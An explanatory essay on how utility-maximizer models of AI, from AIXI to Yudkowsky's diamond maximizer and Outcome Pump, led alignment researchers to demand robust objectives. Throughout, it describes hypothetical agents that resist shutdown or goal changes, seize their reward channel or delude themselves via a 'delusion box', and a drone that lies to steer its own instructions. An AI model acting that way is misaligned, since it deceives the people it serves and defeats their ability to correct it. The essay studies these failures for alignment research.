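# How utility-maximizer models of AI made robust objective specification seem mandatory

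## The argument in brief and the ideas it uses

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the early work, from about 2000 to 2016, modeled an advanced AI as a utility maximizer, an agent that scores every outcome it could bring about and takes the course of action with the highest expected score. If that model is right, a mistake in the scoring becomes more dangerous as the agent becomes more capable, because a more capable agent is more likely to find the unusual cases where the score is high but the result is terrible. Several writers concluded that people would have to write down a goal that stays safe however hard a machine pursues it. Engineers built the AI systems of the 2020s differently, by training neural networks on examples and feedback without ever writing down a goal for them. Researchers disagree about how much of the older conclusion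 still applies.

### Scores, plans and argmax

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. (The rule can also score whole histories, meaning everything that happens from start to finish, and not just the state of things at the end.) Suppose engineers build an agent to make diamonds, and let its utility be the number of grams of diamond it has made by the end of the year. The agent can't know in advance how a plan will turn out, so it needs a way to score gambles. Expected utility does this: take each result a plan might have, multiply its utility by its probability, and add up the products. As a formula,

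EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

where P(outcome | plan) is the probability of an outcome if the agent carries out the plan, U is the utility function, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Here are three plans, with invented numbers.

| Plan | If it works | If it fails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one press in a laboratory | 90% chance of 100 g | 10% chance of 20 g | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 |
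| Build a small factory | 50% chance of 1,000 g | 50% chance of 100 g | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = 550 |
| Divert the whole city's electricity to a hundred presses | 60% chance of 2,000 g | 40% chance of 0 g | 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 1,200 |

Argmax is the operation of picking the highest-scoring option from a set. An argmax agent scores every available plan and carries out the one with the highest score. In this example, the engineers told the agent to score plans by grams of diamond, and it takes the city's electricity because that plan yields the most. The agent has calculated correctly, but its score counts only diamond, so cutting off a hospital's power doesn't lower it.

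The engineers can repair the function by subtracting 1,500 for a blackout. Diverting the electricity now scores 1,200 − 1,500 = −300, so the agent builds the factory, which is presumably what the engineers wanted. The repair is good enough when these three plans are the only options.

Those three plans are a tiny part of the plan space, which is the set of all action sequences an agent could carry out. Ten possible actions at each of twenty moments already make 10^20 plans. One plan in the space leaves the city one percent of its electricity. If the engineers defined a blackout as a total loss of supply, that plan avoids the penalty and scores nearly 1,200, so the agent chooses it. The engineers can patch the definition again, but the agent will then search the plans that the new patch fails to cover. A robust objective is a goal specification whose highest-scoring plans are still good when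 a very capable agent searches for them without limit, so it doesn't need repeated patching.

### The diamond problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) posed the problem of describing a program that would make about as much diamond as physics allows if run on an impossibly large but finite computer. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much to shape the early alignment literature. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition, which makes the problem a test of whether alignment is hard only because human values are complicated. Yudkowsky thought the problem was still extremely hard with this simple goal.

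His definition says that a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and that it counts as diamond while covalent bonds join it to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that all carbon atoms spend in that condition, with time measured as in relativity. An early version of the page gave the number of neighbours as three, and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked in the comments whether it should be four. Carbon atoms with exactly three carbon neighbours make graphite, so a maximizer using the early version would have made graphite instead of diamond. The mistake was easy to catch in such a short definition, but a definition of human welfare would be much longer, and mistakes in it would be harder to catch.

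Even the corrected version leaves a problem that unlimited computing power doesn't remove. The definition refers to protons and bonds, but the agent has to work out what physics its universe follows, and it may end up describing the world in terms that include neither. Someone then has to say what in the new description counts as a diamond. Yudkowsky calls this ontology identification, and he thought it was probably the main difficulty left after he removed other complications, such as the agent having to reason about itself. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano liked the example but, in a comment on the page, doubted that it was much easier than the thing people really care about.

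### The four steps

The case for robust objectives, put as briefly as possible, goes like this:

1. A sufficiently capable AI will act as a maximizer of some utility function.
2. A maximizer searches a vast plan space.
3. That search finds whatever errors the utility function contains.
4. So the utility function must be safe under unlimited optimization.

Current statements of the opening premise are milder than the list suggests. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) claims that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior, which means persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which finds another plan when an opponent blocks one and keeps trying to win whatever the opponent does. But a system could fit that description without ranking all outcomes on a single scale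 and without picking the best plan it could find. Showing that a goal-oriented system is also a maximizer takes a further argument, usually one based on coherence theorems. These theorems prove that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of one utility function. The evidence on the premise therefore includes both what those theorems establish and what researchers find when they measure whether the preferences of actual language models fit a single utility function.

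The claim about search is true by definition of some idealized agents, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. Real machines have limited computing power. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 talk at Google, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote the operation as "sorta-argmax": the program spends some time looking through actions, predicts which ones lead to high scores, and outputs one that scores relatively high. Soares rightly remarked that accurate prediction and smart search are basically the whole problem of AI, but this means the description gives very little detail about how a capable system does either. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether they contain anything like a search over plans, and how wide that search is.

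Soares illustrated how a search finds errors in its objective with the broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron. The broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The first fault is that the score leaves out things Mickey cares about, and Soares supplied a few: −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone dies. The second fault is harder to see because the score has a ceiling and so looks modest. The broom maximizes the *expected* score, so even when it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it can gain a little by fetching more water in case there's a leak. Adding the missing terms would not fix this, because the expected score never quite reaches 1 and the broom can always use spare resources to raise it.

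*Goodhart's Curse*, an entry written for the same site as the diamond problem, gives the general form of the claim. When a powerful agent optimizes a stand-in for what people value, its search will tend to settle where the stand-in most overstates the value. This results from selection, not malice, and the optimizer's curse (the tendency of the top-scoring option to be one whose score is too high by mistake) gets worse as the agent compares more options. According to the entry, nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for this, but later mathematical work has supplied some. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues (2022) that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the expected score while lowering the expected true value. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and how often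 it does depends on the errors and on the strength of the search.

Engineers normally fix mistakes after they see them, but the maximizer model implies that an AI would resist such fixes. An AI that maximizes diamonds makes fewer of them if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so plans that prevent either score higher. Soares drew this conclusion for the off switch, and MIRI extends it to any attempt to change the goal. On this model, the objective therefore has to be specified correctly from the start.

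In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky turned the demand into a design rule. Developers should ask what the AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly, and treat a destructive answer as a bug, even if the real system is unlikely ever to have such power. He compared this to NASA learning that an alignment of four planets would make a rocket's engines explode. NASA would fix the program even if the next alignment were a century away.

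An AI could pass the test without a perfect utility function, however. For example, it would pass if it noticed an unexplained jump in its own abilities and paused until its programmers had approved their use. Soares, too, allowed that the answer might be a system that achieves goals without optimizing an objective function in the traditional sense. So even the people who pressed the demand hardest accepted that it might be met without a flawless goal. Carlsmith goes further in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*. He recalls that reading Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom left him picturing alignment as building AIs whose values people would be happy to see optimized more or less arbitrarily hard, and he now thinks that is the wrong standard to focus on. He prefers to start from goals such as avoiding a takeover by misaligned systems, which an AI with imperfect values might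 still satisfy.

### Written goals, training signals and learned aims

The four steps describe an agent that runs on the function its engineers wrote, so it is important to distinguish three things that people loosely call an AI's goal. A written goal is a specification that the system itself uses to choose, as the diamond agent uses its count of grams. A training signal is a score that engineers use to adjust a network while it learns; depending on the method, it is called a loss function or a reward function. A learned aim is whatever the trained system ends up pursuing, if it pursues anything in particular. The training signal is the easiest to mistake for a utility function, because a programmer writes it, it assigns numbers, and textbooks on reinforcement learning (training by reward) often describe the agent as maximizing it.

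The way training works shows that the loss function is not a goal written into the finished network. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights, often hundreds of millions of them or more. Engineers start with random weights, feed the network an example and compare its output with the desired one. The loss function turns the difference into a single number, the error. An algorithm then works out, for every weight, how fast the error would change as that weight increased. The list of these values is the gradient, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the error. If a weight stands at 0.30 and its entry in the gradient is +2, a step size of 0.01 takes it to 0.28. The computer repeats this over an enormous number of examples. With rewards in place of desired outputs, a similar adjustment makes the actions that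 led to high reward more likely in similar situations. When training stops, only the calculation and its final weights remain. The loss function is part of the training program, and the finished network contains no line instructing it to "make diamonds" or even "keep the loss small". MIRI says that modern AIs are "grown", not designed, and quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who likened designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution.

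On this view, the diamond example may not require anyone to define diamond. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) tells a deliberately speculative story of how this could work. Engineers begin with a network that has already learned a lot about the world, including a concept of diamond, from large amounts of data. They reward it for approaching diamonds, then penalize it for approaching other objects, so that it doesn't learn "go to shiny objects" or "go to gems" instead. If that works, the network's own concept of diamond triggers steering toward typical diamonds, and nobody has to decide exactly which molecular arrangements count. Turner wanted an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, and said explicitly that he was not trying to get a diamond maximizer, which he thought extremely hard to produce. He left open how to ensure that the right concept forms and whether it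 would survive as the system grew smarter.

Outer alignment is the problem of finding a training objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective. MIRI regards both as unsolved and now calls inner alignment the more fundamental. It argues that developers are far from facing the old danger of a carelessly specified goal, because they have no reliable way to give a system a chosen goal at all. If so, even a perfectly robust objective would be of little use today, because nobody could install it. MIRI still holds that almost any goal would be unsafe in a powerful enough optimizer, but it expects current methods to produce a system that pursues unpredictable proxies of its training target.

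The argument's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection optimized for one simple target, the spread of genes, but produced people who like sweet and fatty food, a taste that led them to good nutrition until junk food existed. One case is weak evidence for a general rule, and MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. But MIRI argues that the similarity that matters is that both find simple, barely sufficient solutions first and build on those.

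## AIXI and the question of what it should maximize, 2000 to 2012

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter first published the theory of AIXI in April 2000. He intended it as a definition of intelligence and knew that no computer could run it exactly. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he remarked that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because it is hard even to state precisely what problem a driver solves. He proposed AIXI as a statement of the whole problem of AI.

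### The equation

AIXI takes turns with its environment. In cycle k it outputs an action, aₖ. The environment returns an observation, oₖ, such as a camera image, together with a reward, rₖ, which is just a number. Rewards can be rare: in chess the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The exchange lasts m cycles, a lifetime that the designer fixes in advance. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) Hutter wrote the agent's rule for choosing an action in one line:

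aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The braces after each max or Σ show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read starting from the right-hand end. T is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. (Hutter calls it U, but T avoids confusion with a utility function.) Each q is a program that takes the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards, so it is one complete guess about how the world works. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches everything the agent has seen so far, followed by one possible future.

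Every program that passes this test has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favors simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had devised this weighting in the 1960s as a universal method of prediction. AIXI learns by dropping programs once their output disagrees with what it sees.

The square brackets hold the reward the agent would collect from now until the end of its life. To their left, maxima and sums alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next. Each maximum picks the best action at that point, and each sum averages over what the environment might send back. The argmax at the far left gives the action that AIXI takes.

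### One decision, worked through

Suppose an agent faces two levers and has two presses left. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only two programs are possible, although the real formula includes every program.

| Program | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 3 bits | 2^(−3) = 4/32 | 5 | 0 |
| Long, 5 bits | 2^(−5) = 1/32 | 5 | 20 |

With only one press remaining, the left lever would score 5 × 4/32 + 5 × 1/32 = 25/32, and the right lever would score 0 × 4/32 + 20 × 1/32 = 20/32. The agent would press the left lever.

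When two presses remain, the calculation starts with the second. If the agent presses the left lever first, it gets 5 under either program and learns nothing. Pressing left again brings the total to 10 under both programs, for a score of 10 × 5/32 = 50/32. Switching to the right lever would score only 5 × 4/32 + 25 × 1/32 = 45/32, so pressing left first is worth 50/32.

If the agent begins with the right lever, the result tells it which program is true. A reward of 0 eliminates the long program, so the agent goes back to the left lever and ends with 5, which contributes 5 × 4/32 = 20/32. A reward of 20 eliminates the short program, so the agent presses right again and ends with 40, which contributes 40 × 1/32 = 40/32. Together that makes 60/32, and AIXI presses the right lever first. (The weights add up to 5/32 and not 1, but this rescales every score equally. Dividing by 5/32 gives expected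 totals of 12 points for right and 10 for left.)

The formula has no term for exploration. The agent tries the risky lever because the maximum for the second press is taken inside the sum over results of the first, so it can choose its second press after seeing what the first one paid. If it had to fix both presses in advance, its best plan would be to press left twice, worth 50/32. But exploration isn't guaranteed. If the long program had one more bit, its weight would fall to 1/64. Beginning with left would then be worth 90/64 and beginning with right 80/64, so the agent would never learn whether the risky lever pays 20.

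### What the model takes for granted

The formula sums over infinitely many programs, so no computer can evaluate it. Hutter describes AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but could not in general tell when it had settled. He also defined a restricted version, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to length l that run for at most time t. Its computation time still grows like t × 2^l, and 2^l is about 10^301 for programs of just 1,000 bits. Much rougher approximations do run, and one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

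The model also places the agent outside its world. Hutter represents agent and environment as two separate machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes. Each has a private work tape, so nothing in the environment can read, damage or rewrite the agent's program. A real machine would be made of the same stuff as everything around it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, whom AIXI models well, with Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to influence and has to worry about threats arising inside herself.

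The third assumption matters most for the history of alignment. Hutter wrote in 2003 that most facets of intelligence amount to maximizing some utility function, but that outside special cases "we know neither the utility function nor the environment" in advance. AIXI has a full theory for handling the unknown environment, the weighted sum over programs, but in place of the unknown utility function it has only a number that comes in with each observation. Hutter explained that he built the model this way because humans would eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The theory therefore covers how to get reward and leaves it entirely to the people handing out reward to decide what deserves it. Even its optimality results, such as the proof that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, concern only the collection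 of reward.

In 2012 Hutter imagined putting an AIXI brain into a humanoid robot, with a reward that combined the state of its battery and body with praise and punishment from a teacher. He listed as open questions whether the robot would manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward, and whether pure reward maximizers would be friendly, or would be psychopaths or killers. He also asked whether it would take "drugs", meaning hack its own reward system. He answered "likely no", because a drugged agent would die and lose its future reward, though he also pointed readers to an opposing argument.

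### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) starts from an agent built like AIXI but drops the assumption that the agent cannot alter its own inputs. It places a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. The box can change observations before the agent receives them. At first it passes everything through unaltered, but part of every action is a program for the box, so the agent can make itself see whatever it likes. The box stands for any real way an agent could tamper with its inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward.

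They asked what four kinds of agent would do with it. For the reinforcement learner, which wants the largest possible sum of rewards between 0 and 1, the answer takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Setting the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least p. Leaving the box alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, which generously assumes that honest work earns full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is certainly better once

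p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 without the box will therefore use it by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this sure.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal but still uses the box. Its utility is 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each extra step halves the value of getting there. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten real steps, but a sequence of three observations from the box would satisfy the test. The agent uses the box once it assigns a probability above 2^(3 − 10), which is less than 1%, to the box working. The prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, sets the box to produce something easy to predict.

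Only the knowledge-seeking agent had no lasting use for the box, because it tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and fake observations give it no information about the real one. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best suited to artificial general intelligence. That conclusion holds only if the agent just has to behave as designed, since an agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to care how its experiments affect people.

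In the second half of the paper, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. Once a reinforcement learner has set the box to show 1 forever, only a change to its program can lower its reward. Ring and Orseau studied a simplified case in which the only possible change replaces the agent with a "simpleton" that permanently sets the reward to 0. The optimal reward maximizer then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its original code. It can still plan against threats because the box alters only the reward, so its information about the world remains true. This undercuts Hutter's reason for thinking that AIXI would refuse drugs, since an agent can fake its reward and still stay alive.

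The paper is more suggestive than conclusive. It presents most of its results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems. The equivalence with a survival agent holds for an agent that already knows its environment, and the paper only assumes that a learning agent would come to behave the same way. The basic worry was not new in 2011. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

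### Replacing reward with a utility function

Daniel Dewey drew a more general conclusion in his AGI 2011 conference paper, *Learning What to Value*. He argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and humans don't have that goal. If engineers reward a machine for each gram of diamond it makes, it can get reward by making diamond or by taking over the switch that sends the reward. It does what the engineers want only as long as making diamond is the better way to get reward. Giving reward more carefully doesn't change this, because the machine's estimate of its future reward takes into account what the engineers will do and how it could influence them.

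Dewey's alternative was to remove the reward term. In simplified notation, let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let P(h | past, a) be the probability of that history if the agent now takes action a and goes on choosing by the same rule. A reward maximizer and Dewey's observation-utility maximizer then score an action as follows:

Reward maximizer: value(a) = Σ_h P(h | past, a) × [rₖ + … + rₘ]

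Observation-utility maximizer: value(a) = Σ_h P(h | past, a) × U(h)

Only the last factor differs, but it changes how the agent treats tampering. The reward maximizer gives a high score to any future with large rewards, including one in which it has seized the switch. The observation-utility maximizer scores every future with its current utility function. If its U counts grams of diamond, it refuses an offer to rewrite U to always return a million, just as a diamond maximizer resists any new goal.

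Readers of a draft objected that this was not a real difference. Bill Hibbard, another contributor to the AIXI literature, argued that any observation-utility maximizer can be rewritten as a reward maximizer whose rewards are all 0 until the last cycle, when the reward equals the utility of the whole history. If so, Dewey's agents should have the same problems as reward maximizers. Another critic pointed out that a physical machine has to compute U somewhere in its hardware, and the agent might tamper with that part. Dewey answered that a designer can't define rewards to equal a formula, because they come from the environment, and that an agent has no motive to corrupt a calculation if its present goal isn't about the calculation's output.

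Dewey seems right about the motive to edit the utility function, but his answer doesn't cover faked evidence. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is a simple observation-utility maximizer, and it still uses the delusion box. If U is calculated from the amount of diamond in the camera image, an agent can raise it by putting a screen showing diamond in front of the camera. Penalizing suspicious actions would only lead to the same series of patches as the blackout penalty.

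The formal definition is also so broad that, as Dewey himself noted, every agent is an observation-utility maximizer of something. If U is 1 when each action in the history is the one a given agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise, then maximizing U reproduces that agent's behavior exactly. So we can't predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it is an observation-utility maximizer. The prediction depends on the particular U, which AIXI's designers never had to write.

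### Learning the utility function

Dewey knew that people can't write down what they value, and the main proposal of his paper was an agent that starts out uncertain about its utility function and learns it. The designers supply a pool of candidate functions and a rule that says how strongly any given history supports each candidate. The agent scores an action like this:

value(a) = Σ_h P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

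The inner sum runs over the pool, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything that happens in h. *Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule with a drone bringing someone a sandwich. The correct utility function depends on whether the person is at home or at work, and the drone should update its goal when it finds out.

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula can go wrong. Suppose the person is equally likely to be at home or at the office. A delivery to the home always succeeds, a delivery to the office succeeds 60% of the time, and a successful delivery to the right place has utility 1. If the drone asks where the person is and then flies there, it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Now suppose it can also send a false message about a burst pipe, which makes the person hurry home. The history then contains strong evidence that "deliver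 to the home" is the correct function, and the delivery succeeds. This scores 1.0, so the drone sends the message.

P(U | h) depends on the whole future history, which the agent partly controls, so a value learner can raise its score by arranging to be told that it should want something easy to achieve. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out conditions under which some types of agent face this problem and constructed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. For the drone, a designer could write the rule so that only the person's location before any message counts as evidence, but this would block only one form of manipulation.

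With value learning, designers don't have to write one correct utility function. But before the agent starts, they still have to specify a pool of utility functions that includes a good one, and a definition of evidence that points to it even when the agent has reasons to steer the evidence elsewhere. Dewey saw this as progress because he thought the conditions on value learners were in some ways less demanding than those on other designs.

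### Utility on a learned model of the world

Hibbard addressed the delusion box more directly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defined utility on the agent's model of its environment, whereas Ring and Orseau's agents had looked only at their inputs. The agent learns this model from both its observations and its actions, so its utility depends on both. Suppose such an agent values diamonds and programs a delusion box to show a room full of them. Its model includes the box and how the agent programmed it, so it predicts an image of diamonds but no additional diamonds, and the agent's utility does not increase.

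Designers had long defined utility on world models they had programmed themselves. Hibbard's contribution was to define it on a model the agent learns, which is harder because nobody knows in advance what the model will contain. He acknowledged that the method needs some assumptions about the environment. It also faces the problem of ontology identification, which Yudkowsky encountered with the diamond maximizer, because someone has to specify what in the learned model counts as a diamond.

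Hibbard's proposal also depends on the accuracy of the agent's model. In a short later account, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he wrote that if he modeled a pistol on a table as a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He concluded that an agent with a bad model would fail seriously in ways much simpler than self-delusion. That is a fair defense of his proposal against the delusion box, but those simpler failures would still be dangerous.

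By 2012, it was clear that reward had let AIXI's designer avoid specifying what the agent should value. Whoever handed out the reward could decide that case by case. Once researchers gave up reward because a capable agent would take control of it, the designer had to specify the agent's values in advance and in mathematics. Armstrong called coding values directly into an agent "a very challenging task" in which mistakes might have strong negative consequences.

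### AIXI with any utility function

The mathematics of an AIXI that maximizes something other than reward took much longer to settle. Hibbard and others suggested alternatives, and Alex Mennen proposed a utility-maximizing variant in December 2012. Wyeth and Hutter gave a rigorous general treatment in December 2025, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their motive was partly safety. They cite an argument by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) that advanced agents would interfere with the provision of their own reward, and they say AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it was given. They suggest that, for alignment, one might want a utility function that users can specify and replace.

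Wyeth and Hutter's version replaces the sum of rewards with a function u that assigns a number to every possible history, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected u. For some choices of u, no best policy exists. Suppose an agent gets 1 − 1/t for pressing a button for the first time at step t, and nothing if it never presses. Pressing at step 10 yields 0.9 and pressing at step 100 yields 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever yields nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring u to be continuous, which roughly means that the first t steps of a history must determine its utility more and more closely as t grows. They show that an optimal policy exists for any continuous u.

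Another complication is that some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output after a while, and no algorithm can weed them all out in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. With ordinary rewards, a dead agent keeps what it has earned and gets nothing more. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 half the time and kills the agent the other half. If rewards at each step are worth half those at the step before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3.

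A general utility function provides no running total of rewards to use as a default, so the designer has to assign a value to any history that ends early. Wyeth and Hutter also consider interpreting the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. They use the Choquet integral, a kind of average that assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. If 80% of the probability goes to histories worth 8, and the other 20% is missing after a beginning whose worst continuation is worth 3, the value is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. If the missing probability is instead interpreted as death, the designer could assign the early ending a value of 0 and get 6.4. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, the pessimistic method gives the same answer as ordinary AIXI. It also makes the value easier to approximate by computer, though still not computable. But Wyeth and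 Hutter concede that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

None of this narrows the choice of u much. Continuity excludes functions that have no best policy, but it doesn't ensure that the best policy is good for anyone. If later cycles count for less and less, a function that tracks human welfare and a function that counts dark pixels in the camera image can both be continuous, and each then has an optimal agent.

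## How a goal came to need exact specification, 2001 to 2016

Yudkowsky had been working toward exact goals by a different route since 2001, well before AIXI's critics replaced its reward with a utility function. He began by warning against goals that an AI treats as final.

### Goals as hypotheses

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that help people and don't harm them, even after improving themselves far beyond the human level. He assumed that any real AI would predict the results of its actions and choose the action with the most desirable results. In his simplest diagram, the AI takes an action because acting has a desirability of 23.75 and not acting has a desirability of 8.94. This is how a utility maximizer reasons, but he put little effort into writing down the correct goals. He said that the field did not consist of drawing up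 "endless lists of proscriptions", and that errors in an AI's moral content would be small risks if the AI could learn and correct them.

Yudkowsky was more worried about an AI whose top-level goals were "correct by definition". Like the diamond maximizer, such an AI would resist a change of goal. If it had three goals and its programmers tried to delete one, it would stop them, because its future self would otherwise pursue only two. He wanted the AI to treat its current goals as hypotheses about the real content of Friendliness, something outside itself that its programmers know more about. It would then treat a correction from them as evidence about that content.

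In his example, an AI is considering an action that is Friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds. In 72,000 worlds the action is Friendly and the programmers say so, while in 100 it is unFriendly and they approve it by mistake. Their approval therefore raises the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly from 90% to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86%. The programmers correctly object in 9,000 worlds and wrongly object in 9, so their disapproval makes the AI 99.9% sure that the action is unFriendly. An AI that reasons this way has a motive to ask the programmers and no motive to block their answer.

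Yudkowsky also saw that if certain signals simply raise or lower the strength of a goal, calling that strength a probability doesn't make it one, and the AI will end up pursuing the signals. Dewey's value learners had the same weakness ten years later, as in the example of the drone that sends a false message to change its own instructions.

The 2001 design required correct machinery for learning values rather than an exact list of them. Yudkowsky asked designers to plan for an AI that became superintelligent within weeks or hours, and to assume that programmers had to avoid every unrecoverable error. He ruled out solutions that depended on the AI having limited intelligence, because they would eventually fail. This was an early form of the demand for a goal that stays safe under unlimited optimization.

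### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a well-known illustration of a badly specified goal. Your mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't go in to get her. You have an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until it gets an acceptable result. You use a photograph to identify your mother to the pump, and you set it so that a reset is less likely the farther she is from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the center of the building.

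Some invented numbers show why the pump favors the explosion. Suppose firefighters would normally carry her 20 meters away with probability 1 in 10, and an explosion would throw her 100 meters with probability 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the pump accepts a 20-meter result once in a billion tries and a 100-meter result once in a thousand. The rescue then has a weight of 0.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁰ and the explosion 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, so the pump is a thousand times more likely to produce the explosion.

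With a gentler setting, the pump might accept the 20-meter result once in a hundred tries and the 100-meter result five times in a hundred. The weights are then 10⁻³ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the rescue is 200 times more likely than the explosion. The wish is equally incomplete in both cases, but the disaster happens only when the pump pushes hard enough to overcome how unlikely an explosion is. Later designs called quantilizers are meant to make use of this.

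In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, you ask a wish-granting machine called the Outcome Pump to get your mother out of a burning building. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The pump has a Regret Button, and every wish heavily penalizes futures in which you press it, but a burning beam kills you before you can. You also care about your mother's health, her state of mind and, to a smaller degree, the family dog, and no one can predict which of these concerns will matter. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

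*Complexity of value*, an entry on Arbital, the site that hosted the diamond problem, expresses the same idea as a claim about programming. It claims that nobody could write one page of Python that encodes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves. The entry concedes that no one can definitively settle this without first settling what makes a value judgment correct.

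Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that some small omissions from human values would be disastrous, which goes further than saying those values are complicated. His example was a mind that had nearly all human values but lacked boredom, and so would replay one highly optimized experience until the end of time. He thought the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found.

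That result depends on maximization as well as on the missing value of boredom. Suppose one experience scores 10 per unit of resources and another scores 9. A maximizer without boredom puts all its resources into the first. An agent that divided its resources roughly in proportion to the scores would put about 47% of them into the second. Its future would have less variety than people want, but it wouldn't be one moment repeated forever. Yudkowsky described minds that pick the top option, and he left the full defense of his thesis to the hundreds of posts he had already written.

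In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), presented at the same conference as Dewey's paper, Yudkowsky called the problem solvable but not simple. He recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit from them, rather than have people write out human morality by hand.

### The Golem Genie

Two of his colleagues, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), made the demand for exactness more explicit in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They avoided the word "intelligence" because people associate it with virtues such as honesty, and wrote instead of a "machine superoptimizer", which is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide range of environments. In their thought experiment, an unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe until the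 end of time. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told.

The genie has two properties, superpower and literalness. It can reshape the physical world, so its most efficient method may be one that no human would expect. It also recognizes only precise specifications and lacks the common sense that people use to interpret one another. Muehlhauser and Helm then considered what a machine with both properties would do if it followed various moral theories.

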